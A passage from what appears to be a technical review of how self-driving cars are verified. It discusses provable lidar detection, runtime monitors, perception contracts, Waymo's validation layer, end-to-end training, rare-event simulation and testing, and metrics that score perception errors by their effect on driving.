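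Since the detector is simple geometry, Bansal and colleagues could work out when it must succeed. Laser beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to catch enough of them when it is farther away. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The distance at which detection is certain then sets a safe speed:

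v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L the delay before it brakes and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulation, the car braked at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds and had to detect the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The safe speed was 17.71 m/s (about 40 miles per hour), with a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The provable range was therefore about a fifth of the lidar's nominal range of 100 metres.

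They also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counted frame by frame. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as possible misses. When the researchers inspected these cases, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and found that the detector had split the obstacle in two in the other ten, so they counted no real misses. This is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, although the researchers were judging their own detector, and frames from the same scene are too alike to count as thousands of separate tests.

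The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. It would not have covered Herzberg, who was walking across the road, and Uber's car was in any case travelling faster than 40 miles per hour. Many of the people a car could kill are pedestrians crossing the road, and a car with this guarantee still relies on its learned components to avoid them.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

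Another kind of runtime monitor tries to identify distribution shift, where a learned component's inputs differ from its training data. A detector trained mostly in sunshine may perform badly in thick fog, and if the monitor identifies the shift, the car can slow down or hand over to a simpler controller. Developers commonly train an ensemble of networks for the same task from different random starting values, and the monitor compares their outputs on each image. The outputs tend to be similar for familiar scenes and to diverge for strange ones. Other monitors measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of its training images.

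Developers have to choose how much disagreement or distance triggers an alarm. A monitor that checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames raises 36 false alarms an hour, far too many if each one stops the car. Developers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row, but it then reacts later to real fog.

Unfamiliar inputs are also not always the ones a detector gets wrong. A detector may handle a strange-looking lorry correctly and miss a person in a dark coat on an ordinary evening. If none of the networks in an ensemble learned to recognise wheelchair users, they may all miss one and so show no disagreement. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, conclude that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but provide no firm guarantee. Tesla's low-visibility monitor, for example, failed to detect common conditions in some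 of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

### Proofs that allow for perception error

A perception contract limits the error of perception software by specifying, for each true situation, the range of outputs the software may give. It guarantees safety if two conditions hold. Every output the software actually produces must fall within the range (conformance), and the car must stay safe whichever output in the range its controller receives (correctness). Engineers can prove correctness with conventional mathematics, because it concerns the controller and the car's movement, but they have to test conformance on data.

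Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use such contracts while the car is driving. Their method uses the contract to work out which true situations could have produced the perception software's current output. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of them were real. If the software reports a gap of 60 metres and the contract allows an error of ten metres either way, the controller treats the gap as 50 metres. That is below the minimum of 56.5 metres in the earlier example, so the car brakes.

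An experiment in the driving simulator CARLA tested a car that had to follow another and stay in its lane, in 54 scenarios that combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With learned detectors for vehicles and lanes, it left its lane or hit the other car in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The car's speed control already used the RSS formula to decide when to brake in an emergency, so the experiment shows that a sound rule can do little to keep a car safe when its inputs are wrong.

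The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. It fixed all 15 of the unsafe scenarios with one steering method, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, so it may work well in one car and poorly in another.

Miao and colleagues traced the 12 failures to moments when the true situation lay outside the range that the contract allowed. They had estimated that range with a neural network trained on about three hours of simulated driving. The estimated range contained the true situation in 91.2% of test cases, but the proof of safety assumes 100%. More data could raise the figure, but as they acknowledge, any method that estimates the bound from data has the same weakness. It therefore remains difficult to show that a detector is good enough, because that now requires showing that its errors stay within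 the bound.

Two other papers replace the fixed bound with probabilities. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model perception errors statistically. Their model switches at random between detecting the car ahead and missing it, and adds noise to each measurement. They derive a condition under which the average squared error in the car's position relative to its target stays below a fixed limit. They also give a method for designing fast-responding controllers that meet this condition, and apply the method to adaptive cruise control.

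An invented example shows what the condition requires. Suppose the error in the following distance shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while the detector works, and grows at 0.5 per second while it doesn't. If λ gaps in detection begin per second of normal operation, the condition becomes

average length of a gap < 1 / (1 + λ/2) seconds

Two detectors each miss the car ahead about 9% of the time, but only one passes. The first loses the car every ten seconds on average, for one second at a time, which exceeds its limit of 0.95 seconds. The second loses it every second, for a tenth of a second at a time, which is well within its limit of 0.67 seconds.

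*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a bounded bias, such as a sensor consistently overestimating distance, and applies its method to car following. It shows that the system may not be stable if perception errors violate the paper's conditions.

These results are weaker than a proof that the car never collides. An average squared error of four square metres still allows the error to exceed ten metres up to 4% of the time. The controllers in both papers also switch settings when a detection is missing, so they require a signal that it is missing. Tracking software can provide that signal when a car it has been following disappears, but not when it never detected a pedestrian in the first place.

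### Waymo's validation layer

The most widely used system of this general kind is probably the validation layer in Waymo's cars, which checks each path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the layer as independent, "non-negotiable" for expanding safely, and a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

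But the same post describes the layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. Even if the limits are fixed, the system that applies them is at least partly learned, so engineers can't verify it the way they can verify the RSS formula. They have to rely on test results, as they do for any other learned component.

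The layer also depends on the learned driver's perception of the scene. Waymo says that the car's path can be validated during driving using the objects its main model identifies, and that the model also produces signals for this validation. If the model misses a pedestrian, the layer may not reject a path through that person unless it can detect them another way. Neither of Waymo's posts reports how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous paths it lets through.

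Waymo has a practical reason for using AI in this layer. A short formula can check the distance to the car ahead, but traffic law also covers a police officer waving cars through a red light, which probably only learned software can recognise. The layer can therefore check far more than a provable rule could, but without the proof. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence for the whole car and doesn't show how much this layer contributes to safety.

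### Limits that stop the car too often

A car that never moves satisfies every following-distance rule. In practice, a strict safety layer makes a car brake for things that pose no danger. Developers who expect a safeguard to intervene too often may weaken it, as Uber did by adding a one-second delay before emergency braking.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues simulated a learned driver that failed to detect a parked car, with ten runs for each design and no other traffic. When the parked car was in the lane ahead, the learned driver hit it every time. Adding the strict safety layer from *Perception Simplex* stopped the vehicle in time in all ten runs. When the parked car was in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the learned driver on its own finished all ten runs. The strict layer stopped the vehicle unnecessarily in nine of ten runs because it had no information about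 lanes.

Their new design gives the safety layer the learned driver's estimate of where the lanes are. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane. It finished seven of the ten runs. Safety standards generally forbid a safety layer from using such unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane estimate does not depend on the obstacle detector. If the lane estimate and the detector are both wrong at once, the new design is riskier than the strict one, because the layer may place a real obstacle in the wrong lane. Their test assumed correct lane estimates, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

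The safety layer can also send the planner information about the obstacle instead of stopping the car. In a separate simulation, the planner could use this information to look for another path before the layer braked, and it completed 29 of 39 runs. This works only if the planner reacts early enough and can accept such input, which the end-to-end model in the main experiment could not do.

A car that avoids unnecessary stops may still not reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that safety filters mostly check that the car avoids collisions and stays on drivable road. It proposes also checking whether each high-level command still allows the car to complete its trip.

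Developers can also make the limits less strict, but this reduces protection. If a regulator let developers assume that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap in the earlier example would fall from 56.5 to about 48 metres, and fewer drivers would cut into it. But if the vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s², a following car that did only what the rule required would hit it at about 18 miles per hour, even with perfect perception.

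## The case for training and testing the whole system in simulation

Fixed limits work when engineers can write down in advance what the car must not do, but developers such as Tesla and Wayve argue that most driving decisions can't be written down this way. They train one large model to turn sensor data into a path. The model learns from the data which details matter, and the developers judge it by how the whole system drives. The most dangerous situations are too rare to wait for on the road, so much of the testing has to happen in simulation.

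### Why some developers train a single model

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), by Tesla's head of AI, calls the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning "leaky abstractions". For instance, an object list may not convey how uncertain each reading was. In one example, a Tesla waits while chickens cross the road. The movement of a bird's legs helps show whether it is about to cross, but a modular system would pass this to the planner only if an engineer had thought to include it. In another, the car has to choose between driving through a large puddle and moving briefly into the oncoming lane. Rules against each would conflict, and the right choice also depends on how far ahead the car can see.

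In a June 2026 talk with the same title, Elluswamy argued that modular software has a lower performance limit. He also said that a large enough model can learn all the rare cases together, so that fixing one behaviour doesn't break another. In the *ContinualDrive* experiments, however, retraining broke behaviour that had been correct, so this benefit is not guaranteed.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, puts more weight on unfamiliar situations. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that no training set will contain everything a car meets, so the model has to generalise. Wayve demonstrated a car to journalists in Tokyo four months after it first drove there. Kendall thinks that adding a rule-based system to a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds". But he also says Wayve cannot "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations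 go away", and needs a design that can support a safety case.

Early end-to-end systems learned by copying people. NVIDIA's *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) trained a network to follow roads from less than 100 hours of driving, using only the driver's steering as the training signal. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that copying lets small errors build up in a closed loop, and that two paths can be equally close to the human driver's even when one includes needless hard braking. Closeness to the human's path is also a poor measure of driving quality, since *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between plain open-loop error and closed-loop scores.

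Developers therefore continue training in a closed loop. The model drives in a simulator, and either a stronger "teacher" model shows what it should have done in the situations it got into, or a scoring system rewards good driving. Reinforcement learning, which uses these rewards, often takes billions of simulated steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reduces the computation by first training a teacher in an abstract simulator without camera images. A second model then learns from the teacher using simulated images, and the developers adapt only its perception to real ones. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model inside a learned simulator and then used it in a real driver-assistance system.

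Some of these systems already carry passengers. IoT Insider reported that by June 2026, Tesla ran a service with nobody at the wheel in Austin, Houston and Dallas, while Wayve's rides through Uber in London began with a trained driver in the car. Elluswamy said that over 10 billion miles, driving with FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually. But customers have to supervise FSD, so that figure measures the safety of the software and the driver together.

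### Waymo's objection

Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that a purely end-to-end design falls short of the safety standard Waymo needs for a fleet of its size. He said that even the best large models hallucinate, and that a car cannot refresh its answer as a chatbot can. Waymo says it reached this conclusion after trying the same tools, but neither the interview nor the accompanying blog post includes test results.

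Waymo's and Tesla's approaches overlap. Like Tesla, Waymo prefers a few large models to many small ones, and wants data "rather than brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant. Tesla's network can also output vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and written explanations. But Waymo's validation layer relies on such outputs while the car is driving, whereas Elluswamy describes Tesla's extra outputs mainly as aids to training and debugging, which engineers can detach on the car to save computing time.

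Outputs that engineers read after a crash cannot prevent it, and they may not explain it either, because a network can correctly identify a pedestrian in its outputs and still plan a path that hits that person. Waymo's objection therefore has some merit against a system with no check during driving, but it doesn't apply to an end-to-end model whose path another system checks.

### How many examples a single model needs

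Ten years earlier, two Mobileye executives, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), made a mathematical case against end-to-end training in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They first consider a tester who wants to know whether a system fails in a fraction ε of situations or in twice as many. At the higher rate, the first failure appears after about 1/(2ε) situations on average. With far fewer situations, the tester will probably see no failures at either rate and can't tell the two apart. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the tester needs at least tens of millions of random situations, and they expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

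Building the system in parts can avoid this. Suppose a car misses a vehicle only if its camera, radar and lidar detectors all miss it, and each detector misses one vehicle in a million. If the misses were independent, all three would occur together with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for slight dependence by multiplying each probability by a factor c:

P(all T parts fail) ≤ cᵀ × P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T

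With c = 1.1 and three parts, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers only have to establish the one-in-a-million figures. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples without a miss by any detector would establish them with 95% confidence, while testing the combined system directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. The paper calls this advantage exponential because each additional part multiplies the reliability but barely increases the number of examples needed.

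The result depends heavily on c. Suppose heavy spray occurs in one situation in 100,000 and makes each of the three detectors independently miss one vehicle in ten, and the detectors never miss otherwise. Each still misses only one vehicle in a million overall, but all three fail together once in 100 million situations, about ten billion times as often as they would if their misses were independent across all situations.

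Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others. They reason that these vehicles are close, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, but it may not hold when the same event creates the danger and makes it harder to detect, as when a lorry overturns in the car's path. Similarly, the woman hit by Cruise's robotaxi was difficult to track because another car had just thrown her into the robotaxi's lane.

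Finally, the bound for the whole system includes the chance that it fails while every part works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this chance as close to zero, comparable to a burst tyre. But in the Cruise crash, the planner worked as designed and still ignored the forecast collision in the next lane. Supporters of end-to-end training object to modular systems because of this kind of failure.

These replies weaken the case for dividing the system into parts, but testing a single model still takes about 1/ε examples. That requirement applies when situations arise at random, as they do on the road, but in a simulator testers can choose which situations the car faces.

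### Estimating the probability of a rare crash

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in one time step between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. If a crash has probability r in each trial, N plain trials produce rN crashes on average. As with counts of road deaths, the relative error shrinks with the square root of that number and is about

1 / √(rN)

If the probability of a crash in each trial is r = 10⁻⁸, estimating it with an error of 10% requires observing 100 crashes, which takes about 10¹⁰ trials. With 10,000 simulators running ten-second trials in real time, a single estimate would take nearly four months.

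Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Testers draw each trial x from a distorted distribution g instead of the natural one, f. They count each crash as f(x)/g(x) of a crash:

estimated probability = (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all trials that end in a crash

Suppose a car crashes only if the vehicle ahead brakes hard just as another vehicle blocks the next lane. Each event happens independently in one trial in 10,000, so the crash probability is 10⁻⁸. If testers raise both frequencies to one in ten, 1% of trials end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (10⁻⁴/10⁻¹)², or 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, which matches the true probability. The testers still need about 100 crashes for a 10% error, but they get them from 10,000 trials instead of ten billion.

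Real traffic has far more than two possible events. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at the moments that mattered most, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain simulated driving. *TeraSim* (2025) likewise makes simulated crashes more frequent while keeping the estimated crash rate statistically unbiased.

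Altering only a few moments also keeps the weights from varying too widely. A trial's weight is the product of the factors from each altered choice. If the simulator alters 100 choices, and each contributes a factor of 0.9 or 1.1, the weight can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few trials can dominate the estimate. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) addresses the same problem in telecommunication networks.

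The distorted distribution must also give every possible failure some chance of occurring, a condition that *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states formally. If nobody in the simulator ever falls into the road, no number of trials will reproduce what happened in San Francisco.

A precise estimate can still be badly wrong, because the weights depend on the natural frequencies the testers assume. In the two-event example, a hazard further ahead might make one vehicle brake and the other change lanes. If this made the two events coincide 50 times as often as the testers assumed, the true crash probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, yet the test would still give 10⁻⁸ with a 10% error. The estimate can also be wrong if simulated drivers behave unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes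 that simulated crashes often leave out drivers' emergency responses, which makes the other vehicles too aggressive.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely series of events that would make the car crash. At each step, a search algorithm, often based on reinforcement learning, chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a crash and penalised for each unlikely disturbance, so it favours a pedestrian who speeds up slightly over one who sprints into traffic. It is also penalised if a trial ends without a crash, but less so the closer the car came to one, which guides later attempts. Engineers developed the method for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and later applied it to cars.

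The search gives engineers specific failures to fix, but the number of failures it finds is a poor guide to how often the car will crash. Suppose it finds 50 kinds of crash in one software version, each with a probability of 10⁻¹² per trial, and five in another, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The second version is 100 times as likely to crash. A search may also find nothing because it missed the scenarios that cause crashes.

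In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI agents, whose safety depends on how often rare events happen, not on whether they can. They tested their importance sampling method against independent probability estimates for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Car developers have no such estimate of a new car's crash rate on the road.

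### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo adapts its foundation model into a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that generates the surroundings and a Critic that scores the driving. For each role, Waymo first trains a large teacher model. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo then trains smaller student models to reproduce their outputs.

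The Driver practises in the Simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Waymo also uses the Critic to search the fleet's real journeys for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those situations, adds them to the training data and tests the retrained Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has been fixed. Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles each week, as well as tens of billions in simulation, and keeps the Driver from evaluating its own performance. However, the Driver, Simulator and Critic share an underlying model, so they may share its mistakes.

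In February 2026, Waymo announced the World Model, which generates these simulated surroundings. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large set of videos and produces interactive 3D environments. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe in words a change such as snow or nightfall. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

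Waymo's simulation demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The announcement does not report how accurate these scenes are, and accuracy may be impossible to measure directly for the rarest ones. If the fleet has never encountered an elephant, for example, Waymo has no lidar recording of one to compare with the simulated version. Waymo itself says that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when driving without a human.

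### How closely simulated driving matches real driving

A simulator can be too easy and hide real failures, or it can produce failures that would not happen on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first problem false confidence and the second false alarms. They reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Checking only whether the images look real can't show whether the simulated car crashes in the same places as it would on the road.

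Tesla trains its simulator on the same data as its driving model but reverses the task, so that the simulator takes the current video and the car's controls and generates the next video frames for eight cameras. Engineers can then test new software in situations that earlier versions handled badly. Elluswamy showed one such test, which re-created a scene where an earlier version had driven too close to a person walking a dog. The new version left more room. The re-created scene lacked the original's stop sign, which he said was not the important detail. He may well be right about that scene, but the case for end-to-end training rests on the claim that engineers can't reliably say in advance which details matter.

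Other simulators use Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from many small coloured blobs and can show it from new viewpoints. The images deteriorate as the car leaves the recorded path. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the detector inside a driving model. The detector's average precision was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on simulated images from the recorded path and 0.242 on simulated images from three metres to one side. The simulator flags moments when the car has strayed too far for the images to be trusted, but it measures the loss against simulated images from the path, so the flag doesn't account for the larger drop between real and simulated images.

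The same team found that replaying recorded traffic inflated the overall collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the tested car caused. A replayed vehicle keeps its speed even when the tested car brakes in front of it.

Near the recorded path, simulated images can be good enough to produce almost the same plan as real ones. *RealEngine* (2025) found a gap of only about 1% between the scores of plans made from real and simulated sensor data. But the test was open-loop, so the small differences could not build up.

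Closed-loop comparisons with real driving are harder to arrange. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that a real junction never has the same traffic twice, and that controlling the traffic could endanger other people. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by using a 450-metre residential street in Munich with parked vehicles. They tested an end-to-end model of the kind NVIDIA introduced in 2016. Their model controlled only the steering, while the car held 20 kilometres per hour.

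The model completed all three real runs. In a standard version of the simulator CARLA, it failed all three after about a fifth of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once. With images rebuilt from recordings of the street, it completed all three simulated runs, so the earlier failures were false alarms caused by the standard images. The simulated driving still differed from the real driving, since 67% of the car's positions lay outside the intended corridor, by about half a metre on average. The model never failed on the real street, so the experiment could not show whether the simulator would reproduce a real failure.

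NVIDIA tested whether its generative simulator, OmniDreams, ranks driving models correctly. OmniDreams ranked four models across 501 scenes in the same order as NuRec, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) calls this "direct evidence" that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. The evidence is weaker than that because the reference was another simulator, and both used the same simulated traffic and physics. In addition, three of the four models were versions of one model with four, two or one cameras, which should be fairly easy to rank.

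Even if a simulator ranks models correctly, their actual crash rates are also still unknown. In a related NVIDIA test, the better of two models collided in 4.2% of 20-second drives. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that would be about one collision every four miles. The rate may be this high because the scenes were unusually difficult, the research model drives badly, or the simulator produces collisions that would not occur on the road.

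According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies show that test results in its GAIA-3 simulator closely match those from real driving. The company also says it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. Fewer rejections suggest that more of the scenes are usable, but they don't measure how well the tests predict crashes.

The strongest direct evidence comes from another NVIDIA project. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared real drives with simulations of the same scenes, using the same driving software. They looked at how close the car came to other vehicles and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. The real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9 on both measures. The team then used a large number of extra simulations to improve the estimate from the real drives:

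estimate = real average + β × (average of extra simulations − average of paired simulations)

The team calculates β from how strongly the simulated and real results vary together. The simulator doesn't have to be exactly right, since if it always overstated the distance to other vehicles by a metre, the error would cancel in the brackets. For closest distance at intersections, 138 real drives with 781 extra simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone would have. When the team applied the method to a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations saved almost no real tests, so developers have to measure the correlation for each use.

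Luo and colleagues estimate averages over everyday driving and leave rare, severe events to other methods. To apply their method directly to crashes, a company would need enough real crashes to pair with simulated ones. It could pair real and simulated near misses instead, but it would then have to show that near misses predict crashes.

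## Do component and offline test scores predict how the car drives?

A safety case built from learned components relies on their test scores to predict how the whole car drives. Scoring a detector or a planner on recorded data is faster and cheaper than running driving tests. Research so far suggests that a very bad score usually means bad driving, but scores are much less reliable for choosing between good systems. Researchers have mostly measured driving in simulation, so their results do not show whether any score predicts crashes on real roads.

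### What a detection score measures

The most common detection score, average precision, combines a detector's detection rate with its precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Testers first decide what counts as finding an object, such as reporting its centre to within two metres. If they lower the confidence needed to report an object, the detection rate R rises and precision P usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that relates the two:

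AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over classes such as cars, trucks and pedestrians.

The nuScenes dataset, which contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has its own score. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the accuracy of the objects that the detector did find:

NDS = ½ × [mAP + average of (1 − min(1, e))]

Here e is the average error in one property, such as position, size or orientation. If mAP is 0.60 and the errors average 0.30 across all the properties, with none above 1, the NDS is ½ × (0.60 + 0.70), or 0.65.

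Neither average precision nor the nuScenes detection score (NDS) depends on where a missed object was. Suppose a detector finds 19 of the 20 cars in a scene and reports none that aren't there. Its average precision for cars is 0.95 whether the missed car is braking ten metres ahead or driving away 40 metres behind. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, confirmed this for NDS by deleting five vehicles from each scene. The score stayed roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or distant, fast or slow.

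### Scores based on the effect on planning

Philion and colleagues proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change a planner's output. They trained a planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. From a map and a list of objects, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around it, at quarter-second intervals over the next four seconds. They run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the results:

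PKL = Σₜ Σₓ p(x, t) × ln [p(x, t) / q(x, t)]

PKL stands for planning KL-divergence, after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The probability of position x at time t is p(x, t) with the true objects and q(x, t) with the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero.

In an invented example, the planner predicts its own car's position at one future moment, with only two positions possible. With a braking car ahead, it gives a 90% probability that its own car will have stopped and 10% that it will have driven on. If the detector misses the braking car, these probabilities swap, and the PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln (1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses a car far behind and the plan stays the same, the PKL is zero.

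The team also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They added the errors artificially and chose 75 scenes where PKL and NDS ranked the two sets in opposite order. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is good evidence that PKL matches common sense better when the two rankings differ, but the workers were judging short animations, and some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

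PKL also depends on the planner. If a planner has learned to give little weight to people on the pavement, a detector can miss them with almost no effect on its score. A leading detector reported several nonexistent pedestrians in one of its best-scoring moments, but the car was waiting at a traffic light, so the false detections made no difference. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a taxi would need to detect people on the pavement accurately, and they don't recommend using PKL alone.

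Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested more directly whether detection scores predict driving. They ran 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) correlated more closely with driving performance than average precision did. Based on their results, they warned against relying only on planner-based scores. A score that agrees with human judgements of danger may therefore not be the best predictor of how the car will drive.

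Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, identify another weakness of PKL. A large change in the car's path can be harmless, as when the car makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. A small change can be serious if it makes the car hit a real cone. Their alternative, TIP, applies to planners that give each possible action a utility, meaning a number for how good its outcome would be, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. TIP measures how far an error shifts the planner's preference away from the best action:

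TIP = the lowest value, over all other actions a, of [U_q(a*) − U_q(a)] − [U_p(a*) − U_p(a)]

Here a* is the best action given the true scene, U_p is the expected utility in the true scene, and U_q is the expected utility in the scene the detector reports. Suppose a collision has a utility of −10, hard braking −5 and driving on safely 0. With a real obstacle ahead, braking has a utility 5 points higher than driving on. If the detector misses the obstacle, the planner calculates that braking is 5 points lower, so the TIP score is −10.

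TIP accounts for what the car could still have done. In one of Li and Yang's tests, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop. TIP gave its worst score for missing a stationary obstacle 30 metres away, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if the detector had found it. PKL's scores got worse as the obstacle got closer. But detecting the closer obstacles would still have let the car brake earlier and made the collisions less severe, and TIP reflects this only if the planner's utilities depend on impact speed.

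Ten drivers compared pairs of real perception errors from a pool of 258 pairs on which the scores disagreed. They sided with TIP over NDS 82% of the time, but over PKL only 61% of the time. This comparison doesn't reveal that TIP can give the same score to errors with different consequences. In the obstacle example, a ghost in the same place would also score −10, because it reverses the same preference. The original error causes a crash, while the ghost causes an unnecessary hard stop, so a developer who wants to know about injuries has to count the two separately.

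Li and Yang also scored a detector repeatedly during training. NDS tended to keep rising through all 15 passes over the data, while PKL and TIP hardly improved after the seventh. Choosing the version with the highest NDS might therefore not improve driving. Li and Yang advise developers to compare scores only when they come from the same planner, so a safety case that relies on TIP or PKL needs new scores whenever the planner changes.

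### Scores based on braking and injury

Some newer scores don't need a planner at all. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. If the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / [2 × (R − v × t)]

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, R the distance and t the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 14 metres per second has to brake at 3.8 m/s² if it detects the vehicle 30 metres away, and at 6.2 m/s² if it detects it at 20 metres. For a missed object, the score is the highest deceleration required at any moment while the detector is missing it. For a ghost, it is the average deceleration multiplied by the time the ghost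 lasts. One ghost never called for more than gentle braking, but it lasted 19 seconds and would have cost the car about 16 miles per hour in total.

Kaul and colleagues tested three perception systems on two datasets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. A simple count of errors is therefore a poor measure of danger. On nuScenes, for example, CenterPoint produced more ghost cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but its ghosts would have caused a third less unnecessary braking because they didn't last as long. The third system, BEVFusion, had by far the lowest total for ghosts but the highest for missed cars, so the safest choice depends on how a developer weighs ghosts against missed cars.

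These scores also include many false alarms. About 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical on nuScenes were outside the test car's path. They were counted because the collision check has no information about lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, but say the scores are not suitable for safety certification.

Other scores account for how badly someone could be hurt. Volk and colleagues multiply their safety score by 0.5 if a missed object could lead to a serious injury and by zero if it would probably lead to a death, so a single miss can outweigh any number of correct detections. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine object and lane detection in one score between 0 and 1. They weight each missed object by how urgent and how severe a collision would be, and count the worst miss 16 times. The combined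 score depends mostly on whichever task went worse.

Across 159 recorded scenarios in which two vehicles collide, the average F1 score for objects, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.974, while the average EPSM score was 0.552. Part of this gap arises because EPSM also includes lane detection; its safety score for objects alone averaged 0.697. In one scenario that shows the difference more clearly, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as an undetected car approached from the left, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

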